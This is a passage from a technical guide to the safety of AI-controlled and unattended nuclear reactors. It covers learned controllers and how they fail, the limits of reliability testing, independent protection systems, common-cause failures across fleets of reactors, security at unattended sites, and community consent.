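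The 3,000 MW plant usually allows more time when it loses cooling. An hour after shutdown, it produces 30 MW of decay heat. If 100 tonnes of water lie above the fuel and nobody adds more, that heat would boil it away in a little over two hours. A large leak would leave much less time. A crew on site has a good chance of finding and fixing the fault in two hours, but a crew that has to drive in from another town may not. On-site operators are most useful in these slower accidents, and an AI would have to match them there.

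If the 10 MW microreactor has shut down and its passive safety features work, it heats up so slowly that people have days to respond. People are most reliable with that much time, but they can respond just as well remotely, so an operator stationed at the reactor overnight would add little to its safety. The owner would do better to spend the money on a dependable temperature alarm and a repair crew that can get there within the week.

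## Step 5: Ask what an AI controller adds and what can be proved about it

To compare an AI with a human crew, an assessor needs to know how often each fails to correct a fault and how often each causes an accident itself. Human crews have thousands of reactor-years of experience, but AI has almost none on real reactors, so the evidence about it comes mainly from simulators and a few small experiments.

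### What AI does in reactors now

Most of the AI in nuclear plants helps staff find and use information. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that the owners of nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to bring AI into their operations this year, and that most took it. One widely available tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, helps staff search huge collections of plant documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that the California company Atomic Canyon developed it with three industry organisations. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that Constellation, which owns the largest US fleet, already uses it.

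Other tools help with maintenance and diagnosis. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes AI assistants that employees at Southern Nuclear have built for maintenance and for reviewing plant performance. At the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, an AI tool detected miscalibrated sensors before they forced the plant to cut its power, according to Verdantix's *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI*. The consultancy ScottMadden has tracked more than 60 AI projects across the US fleet. In roughly 60% of them, staff use the tool but nobody has measured any operating benefit.

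These are all assistants, and a person reads their output before anything happens in the plant. An assessor can learn very little about how an AI would move control rods from a document assistant's years of good service.

An experiment at Purdue University in Indiana went further, using computers in another state to control a research reactor. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that computers in Idaho had adjusted the reactor's power in real time through a Microsoft cloud centre in Virginia. The engineers started with an ordinary automatic loop that smoothed out small power fluctuations, then added a reinforcement-learning model, a kind of AI that learns by trial and error, running in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The power held steady without anyone on site moving a rod by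 hand.

The team limited what could go wrong by giving the loop only an auxiliary control rod and leaving the reactor's own safety system in full control. The announcement gives no figures for how far the rod could move or how closely the power stayed on target. Purdue's reactor produces only about 10 kW, a thousandth as much as the example microreactor, and a day after shutdown its decay heat would be less than 50 watts. The experiment is good evidence that the data link and software can work together, but hardly any evidence about accidents, because this reactor can't have a serious one.

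Idaho National Laboratory's goals go much further and include autonomous and remote operation, leading to AI-designed reactors that power AI data centres by themselves (Ritter 2025, *AI for Nuclear Energy Applications*).

China has a similar ambition. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences released a road map for building AI into every stage of its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (Institute of Modern Physics, 2026) describes five layers the AI would have: shared data, models of the physics, control of the equipment, coordination between AI agents, and continuous improvement. The test facility is still under construction, and the announcement does not specify whether a person or an AI would make safety decisions.

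Unlike most reactors, this one would have a subcritical core, which can't sustain a chain reaction unless a particle accelerator keeps feeding it neutrons. If the accelerator stops, the chain reaction dies away, whatever the AI is doing with the rest of the plant. The fuel still produces decay heat, so the AI could do harm if it controlled the cooling.

In December 2025, Rian Bahran, the US Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, spoke at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) symposium in Vienna. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported that one of his slides put human intervention in future AI-run plants at under five percent during normal operations. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called this unheard of in safety-critical systems. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist in the audience, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade and that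 people could lose their know-how.

The slide's figure covers only normal operations, but operators matter most during abnormal ones. A plant could meet the forecast and still need a full crew for every emergency.

### How a learned controller turns measurements into action

A conventional controller follows a rule that engineers write down. The most common kind, a PID controller, moves the control rods according to how big the gap is between target and actual power, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Engineers tune one number for each of these three factors and can calculate how the control loop will behave.

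A learned controller replaces that rule with a neural network, which contains thousands of numbers that a computer adjusted during training. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) describes one built for a simulated pressurised water reactor, the most common type of large reactor. It is designed to follow changing electricity demand while keeping the power evenly spread between the top and bottom of the core.

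The network takes in 52 numbers, including the power at six heights in the core, the position of the control rods, the amount of xenon and boron (both absorb neutrons), and the power demand for the next 30 minutes. It multiplies these by numbers set during training, adds up the results, and repeats this in several more layers. It outputs three numbers, which set how much boron or pure water to inject in each of the next three ten-minute periods. Boron lowers the reactivity, and water raises it by diluting the boron.

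The researchers trained this network to imitate a program that searches for the best plan by simulating the reactor. The program sometimes needs a minute for one decision, while the network answers almost at once. They first trained the network on about 80,000 examples of the program's decisions. Then they let the network run the simulated reactor, recorded what the program would have done in the situations the network got into, and trained it again on those decisions.

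A controller can also learn by reinforcement, trying actions in a simulator and receiving a reward for good results. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) trained one to turn the control drums of a simulated microreactor. Control drums do the same job as control rods, by turning a neutron-absorbing side towards or away from the core. The learned controller followed short changes in demand at least as well as a PID controller. Over 300 minutes, the PID controller was more accurate, but the learned one stayed within 1% of the target even though it had trained only on short runs.

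Even a language model can learn to control a reactor's power. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) trained a small one, with 360 million parameters, on simulated power changes. The model takes the starting power and the target power as text and outputs six numbers that set the positions, timing and speeds of two groups of control rods. With 1,000 training examples, it came within 1% of the target power in 6% of tests. With 100,000, it did so in 92% of 2,000 tests and came within 5% in 97.4%.

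These are good results from small networks, and bigger ones would probably do better, but each task is narrow. Lee and colleagues tested one power change at a time, with working sensors and no faults, and they describe their model as one part of a larger safety design. An owner should also ask what the learning adds. If a PID controller can follow demand about as accurately, ordinary automation may save most of the same wages, and engineers can analyse it much more fully. The case for AI is stronger for diagnosing faults and choosing how to respond, but researchers have tested those uses least.

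### How a learned controller can fail

**Unfamiliar conditions.** A network can behave well in situations like its training examples and badly elsewhere. Beja-Battais and colleagues trained controllers that, in familiar conditions, kept the core within its limit throughout 94% to 97% of simulated two-day runs. The researchers also tested them on runs in which power demand changed direction at short notice, which had never happened in training. The controllers stayed within the limit in only 10% to 26% of those runs, although the slow program they had learned from could handle all of them.

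Breaking this limit doesn't amount to an accident, because real plants have further protection. But the drop is large, and only a change of plan by the grid operator caused it. A broken pump or a flooded basement would be much less familiar to the controller.

**Faulty sensors.** A controller acts on its sensor readings, so a wrong reading leads to a wrong action. When Tunkle and colleagues added random noise to the power readings, the learned controllers made smaller errors than the PID controller and moved the drums less. Sensor drift is harder to handle than random noise because the errors are all in the same direction. If the power sensor in the 3,000 MW plant reads 2% low, a controller that follows it perfectly will run the reactor about 60 MW too high. Better training won't help much unless the controller can compare that sensor with others.

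**The wrong objective.** A controller optimizes whatever its designers chose to reward or measure, which may differ from what they wanted. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated fusion device with two targets, the energy stored in the hot gas and a measure of how the magnetic field twists. When it couldn't meet both, it appears to have controlled the twist less accurately, because errors in the energy reduced its reward more. This priority came from how the designers had scaled the two rewards, not from a decision that the energy mattered more.

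Choosing the controller that imitates best can also mean choosing a less safe one. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), a companion paper by the French team, the version that copied the slow program most closely broke the safety limit in 4.7% of runs, while a version that copied it slightly less well did so in 2.2%.

**Intrusion.** Anyone who breaks into the controller can send any command it can. AI also gives an intruder more places to start, such as the training data, the update channel and any link to a remote data centre. The Purdue experiment, for example, linked computers in three states. Bye (2026) notes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that nuclear plants have no direct connection between their office networks and plant systems, but that weak links may exist and attackers are probably already using AI. A separate protection system doesn't help if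 the intruder can reach it too. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the safety controllers.

**Opacity.** Engineers can see every number in a neural network and still not know what it will do next. Beja-Battais and colleagues made their network easier to study by processing slow, fast and forecast quantities separately, and showed that its decisions depend mostly on boron and on the fast-changing measurements. But this doesn't reveal what the network would do with an untested combination of readings. Testing every combination of just one high and one low value for its 52 inputs would take about 4.5 million billion tests. Mathematical proof can cover some networks without trying every case, but Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, warn that such methods have limits and may not suit many nuclear uses.

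**Change after an update.** Retraining can alter a controller's behaviour in ways that ordinary tests miss. Beja-Battais and colleagues trained each design 20 times, changing only the random numbers that the training starts from. In familiar conditions, the share of runs within the limit typically varied by less than one percentage point across the 20 versions of their main design. In unfamiliar conditions, it typically varied by more than 11 points around an average of 25%. An owner could therefore install a new version that passes all the usual tests but is much worse in an emergency.

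A controller that keeps learning while it runs the plant would keep changing. ONR's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the British regulator, concludes that an owner would have to show every possible change is safe, and that this is probably infeasible in most cases.

### What testing can prove

Running the AI for a long time to see whether it fails can do little to settle these doubts when failures have to be very rare. Two papers showed this in 1993: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

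Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, with an average frequency of f per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is:

chance of no failures = e^(−f × T)

To be 95% confident that the true frequency is no higher than f, the tester needs a clean record so long that a worse controller would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it. The formula gives 5% when f × T is about 3, so:

failure-free years needed = 3 ÷ f

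Showing that an AI fails dangerously no more than once in 500 years therefore takes 1,500 reactor-years without a dangerous failure. For a 100 mSv accident, Step 3 set the controller's limit at once in 50,000 years, which would take 150,000 reactor-years to show. The world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years.

A more capable AI is more likely to build a clean record, but the record has to be just as long. Even a controller that would never fail in a million years needs 150,000 clean reactor-years before its record alone can show that it meets the limit.

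Littlewood and Strigini also gave a more intuitive version. If all we know about a system is that it has worked without failure for some period, the chance that it will work for the same length of time again is about even. Ten years without failure are a reason to expect several more, but they provide almost no evidence about the next thousand.

Simulation is very good at finding failures but much weaker at proving that they are rare. Simulators do run much faster than real time. Beja-Battais and colleagues simulated two days with a learned controller in about 20 seconds on one processor core. At that speed, 1,000 cores could simulate 150,000 reactor-years in under a week. But those years would contain only the events that someone had programmed, at frequencies that someone had guessed. The same controllers that stayed within the limit in 97% of familiar runs failed in most of the unfamiliar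 ones, so even an enormous number of simulated years can leave out the conditions in which a controller fails.

In any case, the published tests are far too short. In the 2,000 simulated power changes by Lee and colleagues, the final version never missed its target by more than 10%. By the same rule, we can be 95% confident that such misses happen no more than about once in 670 changes. A plant that changed power once a day could still have one about every 22 months. Bye similarly notes that AI engineers may be pleased with a system that is right 94% of the time, while nuclear control needs failure rates near one in a million, which is 60,000 times lower than that system's.

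Requiring an AI to show that it causes an accident less than once in 50,000 years is partly unfair, because nobody requires this of human crews. No crew has ever shown it, and the figures in Step 4 suggest that many wouldn't pass. Plants with human operators are safe mainly because other equipment stops most of the operators' mistakes, and an AI deserves credit for the same equipment. But operators have a long record that includes real emergencies, and their typical mistakes are fairly well known, whereas both the rate and the kind of mistake are unknown for a new AI.

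### Letting separate equipment carry the proof

The way out is the separate protection system. As Step 3 noted, the AI may make dangerous mistakes more often if something independent usually stops them:

accident frequency = dangerous mistakes per year × chance that the protection system fails

Suppose the protection system fails once in every 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when it has to act. To keep accidents rarer than one in 50,000 years, the controller may cause at most one demand every five years. Showing that takes 15 failure-free reactor-years instead of 150,000. Fifteen identical plants could do it in a year if they run the same software in similar conditions (Step 6 covers the risks of sharing software).

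The table applies this to the limits that Step 3 set for the controller.

| Dose in the accident | Controller's limit | Clean reactor-years needed, AI alone | Mistakes allowed with protection | Clean reactor-years needed, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | Once in 5,000 years | 15,000 | Twice a year | 1.5 |
| 100 mSv | Once in 50,000 years | 150,000 | Once in 5 years | 15 |
| 1 Sv | Once in 500,000 years | 1.5 million | Once in 50 years | 150 |
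| 5 Sv | Once in 5 million years | 15 million | Once in 500 years | 1,500 |

The size of the worst accident decides whether the test is practical. For the microreactor, a few plants could finish the test within months if its source term is right. For a large plant whose worst accident would give someone a dose of 5 Sv, the whole US fleet of 94 reactors would have to run the same AI for 16 years without a dangerous mistake. Even that would be enough only if the protection works as well as assumed.

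If the AI causes one demand during the test, the total time needed rises to 4.7 ÷ f years, so 15 years becomes about 24. Strictly speaking, an update restarts the test, because the new version has no record. An owner who changes the AI every few months would never finish a 15-year test at one plant. The 20 retrained versions described above are a reason to be sceptical if the owner argues that a small change keeps most of the old evidence valid.

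The test also covers only what happens while it runs. Fifteen years will probably include several storms and pump failures, but not the worst earthquake in a thousand years. An assessor should therefore count every time the protection system acted or nearly had to, and use simulations to look for rare conditions in which the AI behaves badly.

Engineers still have to prove that the protection system fails only once in 10,000 demands, which by the same rule takes 30,000 demands without a failure. They can test a simple shutdown circuit by feeding it one false high-pressure signal a minute, and finish in three weeks. If they relied on real demands and the plant produced only one every five years, the test would take 150,000 years, exactly as long as before. A fixed limit on a few measurements also has few ways to go wrong, and engineers can examine each of them. A test bench can't cover an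 AI nearly as well, because the AI's decisions depend on many measurements and on what happened over the previous hours or days.

Bye recommends the same division of work. Engineers would confine the AI to a few inputs and outputs, test it for that use, and base the safety claim on conventional back-up systems.

Software can also supervise the AI controller. Beja-Battais and colleagues added a checker that simulates the next 30 minutes before accepting the network's plan, and hands control to the slow program if the plan would break the limit. This greatly raised the share of runs within the limit, to at least 99.8% in familiar conditions and more than 98% in unfamiliar ones, although the checker rejected only 1.6% and 3.1% of the plans, respectively. Still, a 99.8% success rate over two-day runs means one failure about every two and three-quarter years, and the result depends on an accurate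 model of the reactor. The network was also trained on such a model, so the same error could affect both. A checker like this can reduce how often the protection system has to act, but it shouldn't replace that system.

### When the protection is not independent

Everything above depends on the AI's mistakes and the protection system's failures having separate causes. If the AI makes one dangerous mistake every five years, and one in 100 of those mistakes also disables the protection system, the plant would have an accident about once in 500 years instead of once in 50,000. Even if only one in 10,000 mistakes disabled it, accidents would be twice as frequent as they would be with separate causes.

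Nobody can measure an overlap that small by waiting for it to occur. Butler and Finelli argued that showing that backup computers fail independently takes about as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is reliable. An earlier experiment, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, suggests that shared failures are a realistic worry. They had 27 people write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

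AI could strengthen this effect. In its report for ONR, Adelard expects ready-made industrial products to contain more and more code written by language models. If the same model helped write both the controller and the protection system, one misunderstanding might cause errors in both, even if different companies sold them. Fixed wiring or a mechanical stop avoids most of this problem, though an AI may still have helped design it.

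An assessor has to look for the connections one at a time. Shared sensors are the most common. If the power sensor that reads 2% low also feeds the protection system, that system will act late. A shared power supply or network can disable the controller and the protection system at once. A shared maintenance routine can too, for example if a technician updates both systems from one laptop that carries malicious software.

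Even with no link to the protection system, an AI could undermine it through the reactor itself. Like the operators at Chernobyl, it could put the core into a state that makes the shutdown rods dangerous. The one-in-10,000 figure is also valid only for the kinds of demand in the test, and the AI's mistakes could cause other kinds. A protection system that has passed 30,000 tests with slow rises in pressure may be less reliable against a fast surge from low power.

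For protection, the microreactor may need only a shutdown that the AI can't prevent, but the 3,000 MW plant also needs days of emergency cooling that the AI can't interfere with. The cooling systems have many more parts and connections than a shutdown circuit, and today they also depend on operators. Claiming one failure in 10,000 for that whole chain, with nobody at the plant, would be very ambitious.

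### What regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators in Britain, the United States and Canada have mostly extended their existing principles to AI. Their September 2024 joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses advises developers to start from established safety engineering and to consider how much the AI does on its own together with what would happen if it failed. An AI that moves control rods would therefore face much more scrutiny than one that searches documents.

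The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI has four levels of autonomy, ranging from AI that gives people information to AI that makes decisions without human intervention. The NRC expects to examine systems at the highest level more closely. Verma and Williams considered this plan the most significant guidance in the nuclear sector as of April 2025, but thought regulators had taken few concrete measures.

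Adelard's report is advice to ONR and doesn't set policy. It explains that approval would be difficult because nobody can fully specify what a learned system should do, its reasoning is opaque, and testing can't make up for either. Adelard recommends judging the whole system around the AI, including the people and the automatic monitors that limit it, before looking at the AI itself. For computer-based safety systems in general, ONR's principles already require good development practice and independent checks of the finished product.

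The IAEA's general standard for reactor design matters more here than its 2022 survey of nuclear uses of AI. The standard requires designers to keep protection and control systems from interfering with each other. If they can't show with high confidence that a computer-based safety system is sound, they must provide a different way to do the same job. A learned controller could hardly meet that test on its own, so in practice the standard discourages using AI for safety functions without a conventional backup.

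Canada has long applied this idea to ordinary equipment. Its CANDU power reactors have two shutdown systems, one that drops rods into the core and one that injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The regulator expects each to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If they are independent, both should fail together no more than once in a million demands.

US design criteria for large water-cooled reactors also require protection and control to be separate. But they require the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits only after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls reactivity, such as an accidental rod withdrawal. This is a weakness for AI control, because an AI could withdraw several rods and dilute the boron at the same time in one bad decision. The assessor in Step 1 therefore considers every combination of commands.

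## Step 6: Check what a single-plant calculation leaves out

The steps so far consider accidents at one plant and the radiation its neighbours might receive. A plant can pass every step and still be unacceptable if its owner builds a thousand copies or leaves nobody to guard the fuel.

### A thousand small reactors

In Step 3, a risk limit of one in a million per year allowed one accident every 500 years that gives someone a dose of 10 mSv. If 1,000 microreactors each just meet that limit, the fleet would have two such accidents a year on average. No neighbour would face a higher risk than before, because each lives near only one plant. But only about one year in seven would pass without a release somewhere in the country.

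Some companies plan fleets of this kind. Luongo (2026) reports in *The Microreactor Miracle Meets a Morphing AI-Nuclear Future* that Valar Atomics, whose test reactor started up in Utah in June, talks of deploying units "by the hundreds" on large shared sites. One thousand microreactors like the 10 MW example would produce about as much electricity as three large reactors.

*What are Microreactors?*, a page on the website What is Nuclear, compares one reactor of 1,000 MW (electric) with 1,000 reactors of 1 MW, and finds the risk about equal if each small reactor is 1,000 times safer. That is right if "safer" means less expected harm, but too strict if "safer" means fewer accidents, because each small accident also does less damage. By the figures in Step 3, an accident that gives 10 mSv at 400 metres causes about 0.3 cancer deaths in a city and about 0.001 in the countryside. Two such accidents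 a year would cause about 0.6 deaths a year even if every plant were in a city. By an estimate that the NRC's advisory committee used in 1980, producing the same electricity from coal would kill 25 to 500 people a year.

So deaths are a weak objection to a large fleet of small reactors. The stronger one is that each accident closes land, alarms people and may shut down the other plants. An assessor can limit how often that happens by dividing:

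allowed frequency per plant = allowed frequency for the fleet ÷ number of plants

If a country with 1,000 plants would tolerate one such accident in 50 years, each plant may have one at most once in 50,000 years. That limit is a hundred times stricter than the one based on one neighbour's risk. The US safety goals include no such limit for a fleet.

### One AI in every plant

The arithmetic above assumes that accidents happen separately. If every plant runs the same AI, one bad update could affect all of them on the same day. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to restart many of the machines by hand, and an unattended reactor would have no technician there to do that.

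Engineers call one fault that disables several supposedly independent systems or plants a common-cause failure. The simplest way to estimate it is the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. It splits each unit's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

shared failures per year = β × λ

separate failures per year = (1 − β) × λ

Here β is the fraction of failures whose cause affects every unit at once. For identical pumps or valves, engineers often use values between 1% and 10%.

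Suppose each plant's AI causes a 10 mSv accident once in 5,000 years, which was the controller's share in Step 3, and β is 10%. Separate failures then cause an accident somewhere in the fleet about once every five and a half years. Shared failures happen once in 50,000 years, and each one causes 1,000 accidents at once. The average is still one accident every five years, the same as if all the failures were separate, so the average alone doesn't show that 1,000 accidents could happen together.

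If every plant were in a city, the shared failure would cause about 300 cancer deaths. ONR's upper level for accidents that kill 100 or more people is once in 100,000 years, and this fleet would have them twice as often. But ONR applies that level to a single site, and each of these sites would easily meet it.

Nobody knows the value of β for an AI. Identical copies of a program respond identically to the same inputs, so β could be close to 100% for a faulty update or an intrusion. The fleet-wide failure would then come once in 5,000 years. For a mistake that only a drifting local sensor can trigger, β would be close to zero. The model is also crude, because it only covers faults that affect either one plant or all of them, whereas a winter storm might cause the AI to fail at just the 20 plants in its path. More detailed models use separate probabilities for two, three or more failures together.

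In a report on common-cause failure, the NRC tells analysts to group components that share features such as a job, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. Every AI controller in a standard fleet would belong to one group. The equipment around the controllers might too, because there are proposals to centralise maintenance, testing and operation across whole fleets to make microreactors affordable (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025).

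The proposed Part 57 (Federal Register, 2026) would make it easy to change many plants at once. Owners of reactors built under the same manufacturing licence could apply jointly for licence amendments. Once the NRC had approved a change to the factory design, an owner could usually make the same change without a separate amendment. This is sensible when the change fixes a fault, but it would spread a bad change just as easily. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of New Mexico, California and other states raise the same concern about design defects in general.

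The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports advanced reactors, objects to a related part of the proposal, under which the NRC would expect applicants to consider accidents at several units even if the units are independent. The alliance calls this unprecedented, because the older siting rules require it only where an accident in one reactor could affect the safe operation of another. The objection is fair for reactors that share nothing, but reactors that run the same AI are not independent. The older wording would not cover them, because the fault spreads through an update rather than from a damaged reactor to its neighbour.

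The best defence is again the separate protection system. Suppose an update makes all 1,000 AIs send a dangerous command on the same day, and each plant's protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The chance that at least one plant has an accident is then about 10%, whereas without protection systems all 1,000 would have one. This holds only if the protection systems don't share a fault, which is a strong reason to choose systems that can't be updated remotely.

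An owner can also install each update at a few plants first. If an update has a fault that shows up about once a year at each plant, ten trial plants would almost certainly reveal it within four months. If the fault shows up once in 50 years, the same ten plants would need 15 years to reveal it as reliably. A trial also does little against an intruder who waits until the trial ends. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, which up to 18,000 organisations had installed. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn in *Fission for Algorithms* that commercial language models have similarly vulnerable supply chains and could compromise working plants. Slow trials also delay security fixes.

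### Guarding a site with nobody on it

People who work at a plant notice things that nobody asked them to look for, such as a cut fence or an unfamiliar van. Cameras and sensors can do much of this work without getting tired. But if the AI that runs the reactor also watches the cameras, an intruder who gets into its software can both cut off the guards' view and move the control rods, so an owner should keep the two systems separate.

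An unattended site has one security advantage, because fewer people have routine access to the fuel and equipment. But the danger from insiders moves to the remote centre and the software supplier, where one person might be able to reach every plant.

Security assessors ask whether guards or police would arrive before an intruder could finish. They count the time from when someone detects the intruder, so a thick wall adds little if the intruder breaks through it before the first alarm. Someone must also judge whether the alarm is real, pass the message on and send enough people. If detection, assessment and communication each work 95% of the time, and the police arrive in time in half of all cases, the whole chain works only 43% of the time. Better sensors might help most near a city, but hardly any sensor would help at a site three hours from the nearest police station. The owner of such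 a site has to rely on making the fuel very hard to reach or move, for example by sealing the core inside a heavy, buried vessel.

Part 57 would base security requirements on how much harm an attack could cause. An owner would not have to protect a reactor against sabotage if the worst attack that the NRC requires plants to plan for would leave the dose off the site below 25 rem, even with no operator action. That threshold is 25 times the dose that Part 57 would allow in an accident. Rules on guarding the nuclear material itself would still apply. Other owners would need intrusion detection, assessment, communications and a response, and would have to coordinate with local police. The NRC stages mock attacks at large plants but would not do so at any of these, because it considers the risk too low. That leaves a gap at remote sites, since a drill is the most direct way to find out how long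 the police take to respond.

Theft matters because some microreactors use more highly enriched fuel than large power reactors do. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily, and large power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%. Many small designs, though not all, use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), with between 5% and 20%, because it lets a small core run for years. Four US designs had started up by early July 2026. Of these, the Antares reactor uses HALEU and Deployable Energy's uses 4.9% fuel, according to Luongo, while Aalo plans to use ordinary low-enriched uranium.

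A June 2024 analysis in the journal *Science* concluded that HALEU can be used directly in a weapon, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). That disputes the long-standing view among regulators that uranium enriched below 20% is unsuitable for weapons. Fresh fuel is also less dangerous to steal than used fuel, which is intensely radioactive. The risk of theft from an unattended site is therefore highest when new fuel arrives, and an owner could reduce it a lot by posting guards for those weeks or choosing a design that runs on ordinary fuel.

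### Harms that dose does not measure

An accident can meet the dose limit and still spoil land. The microreactor meets the 10 mSv limit at 400 metres if one part in 3,000 of its iodine escapes. If the same share of its caesium-137 escapes, the division in Step 2 shows that up to 1.2 square kilometres would be contaminated above the level at which the Soviet authorities imposed strict control. An area that size would be a nuisance in a desert but could cover most of a village or an industrial park.

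Part 57 barely addresses harms of this kind. The NRC would exempt projects, including those with many reactors across a region, from a full environmental review if they met conditions such as using a previously developed site. It argues that radiation effects are not significant if doses to individuals and routine releases stay within its limits.

Losing the plants' electricity can also hurt people. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019 after two crashes in which the same flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the US authorities kept it grounded for 20 months. A nuclear regulator would probably do the same to a fleet whose shared AI had just caused a release. If each accident stopped the fleet for six months, and one happened somewhere in the fleet every five years of running, every plant would be shut about 9% of the time because of accidents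 elsewhere. With two accidents per year of running, the plants would be shut half the time. The fleet would become useless as a power supply at accident rates well below those at which the risk to individuals became a problem.

A fleet can fail in this way without any accident. French reactors follow a few standard designs, and in late 2021 their owner, EDF, found cracks in one reactor's pipes. Inspections and repairs at similar reactors helped cut France's nuclear output from 361 billion kilowatt-hours in 2021 to 279 billion in 2022, and France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in over 40 years. A northern village can't import electricity, so it would have to keep paying for diesel generators as backup, however reliable its own reactor was.

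Public trust also affects the calculation. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and it ran none of them from September 2013 to August 2015. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing about 1,280 deaths in 21 cities by 2014. The estimate depends on how much of the price rise came from the closures. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson projected in 2012 that the radiation would eventually cause between 15 and 1,100 cancer deaths, with a best estimate of 130. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that an accident caused by hasty use of AI would create lasting distrust of nuclear power and slow the effort to cut carbon emissions. If they are right, the accident would also harm plant owners who had never used AI.

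### Whether few neighbours make a site fair

In Step 2, moving a release from the city to the countryside cut the total dose 300-fold. That is a good reason to put a hazardous plant where few people live, but it doesn't settle whether those people should accept it, because each of them would receive the same dose as a person in a suburb at the same distance. The same reasoning applies to every hazardous facility, so the same communities can end up with several. The US Environmental Protection Agency counts more than 500 abandoned uranium mines on Navajo Nation lands, and members of the Nation are now among the likely neighbours of new nuclear projects in the south-western states.

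People can also depend on land that looks empty on a map, as the Sámi herders affected by Chernobyl did. A fair assessment would include the radiation doses from local food and what those people would lose if they had to stop eating it.

Who uses the electricity matters a great deal. A village that replaces its own generator with a reactor gets both the risk and the benefit. If the reactor supplies a mine or a data centre, the village may get only the risk, and the owner would have to offer the village something else, such as cheap heat or a share of the income.

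The strongest reply to these worries is that remote communities already live with a hazardous power source, diesel. Nearly 300 Canadian communities, home to about 200,000 people, are not connected to the main grid. Most depend on diesel, and more than half are Indigenous. In 1979 a pipe under the school in Attawapiskat, a Cree community in northern Ontario, leaked over 100,000 litres of diesel. The school closed in 2000 because of the contamination, and the children had no permanent replacement until 2014.

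A diesel power station with the same output as the 10 MW microreactor would burn about 7 million litres of fuel a year and emit about 18,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In a 2007 study in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from oil-fired power in Europe causes about 18 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours. At that rate, the diesel station would cause nearly one death every two years. The figure must be much lower in a thinly populated place. But even if it were a hundred times lower, it would still exceed the expected deaths from a countryside microreactor that, once every 500 years, released a hundred times more radioactive material than its owner had calculated.

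The costs are closer. At $1.50 a litre, a plausible price in the far north, diesel fuel alone would cost about $400 per megawatt-hour. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things the “Nuclear Bros” Don’t Want You to Know*, which is critical of small reactors, estimates that electricity from microreactors will cost two to three times as much as electricity from larger small reactors. It gives a cost of $119 per megawatt-hour for one cancelled project of the larger kind, which implies roughly $240 to $360 for a microreactor. So even on a critic's figures, the reactor could be cheaper than diesel. However, most of these villages need much less than 3 MW, and running a reactor at half capacity almost doubles its cost per megawatt-hour. *Evaluation of Nuclear Microreactor Cost-competitiveness in Current Electricity Markets* (2025) cites an estimate that microreactors could technically serve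 up to 70.9% of people without electricity, but that costs, security and weak institutions cut the realistic market to under 2% in many developing regions.

The harms of diesel are a good argument for offering a community a reactor, but not for running it unattended or for letting anyone else accept it on the community's behalf. Wind turbines with batteries and a smaller diesel station may also be an option, so the community needs to see how the reactor compares with that too.

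### What consent requires

The usual standard, set by the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, is free, prior and informed consent. Under the declaration, governments should seek this consent before they approve projects that affect Indigenous lands, and should make sure that nobody stores hazardous materials there without it. Keeping used fuel at a reactor site would arguably count as storage. The declaration is not binding in itself, but Canada passed a law in 2021 to bring its own laws into line with it.

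Each word in the standard has practical consequences for an AI-run reactor. Consent is hardly free if the only alternative is a failing generator, so a government should be willing to replace the generator even if residents refuse the reactor. Consent isn't prior if the owner picks a village after the NRC has already issued a permit for the whole region. To be informed, residents need to know the dose if the source term is wrong by a factor of a hundred, how long a repair crew would take in winter, and who can change the software. They should also be asked again if the owner later wants to withdraw the operators, since they agreed to a plant that had them. *Integrating Public Perspectives in Microreactor Facility Design* (2025) argues for involving people even earlier, in the design, because microreactors may stand close to homes.

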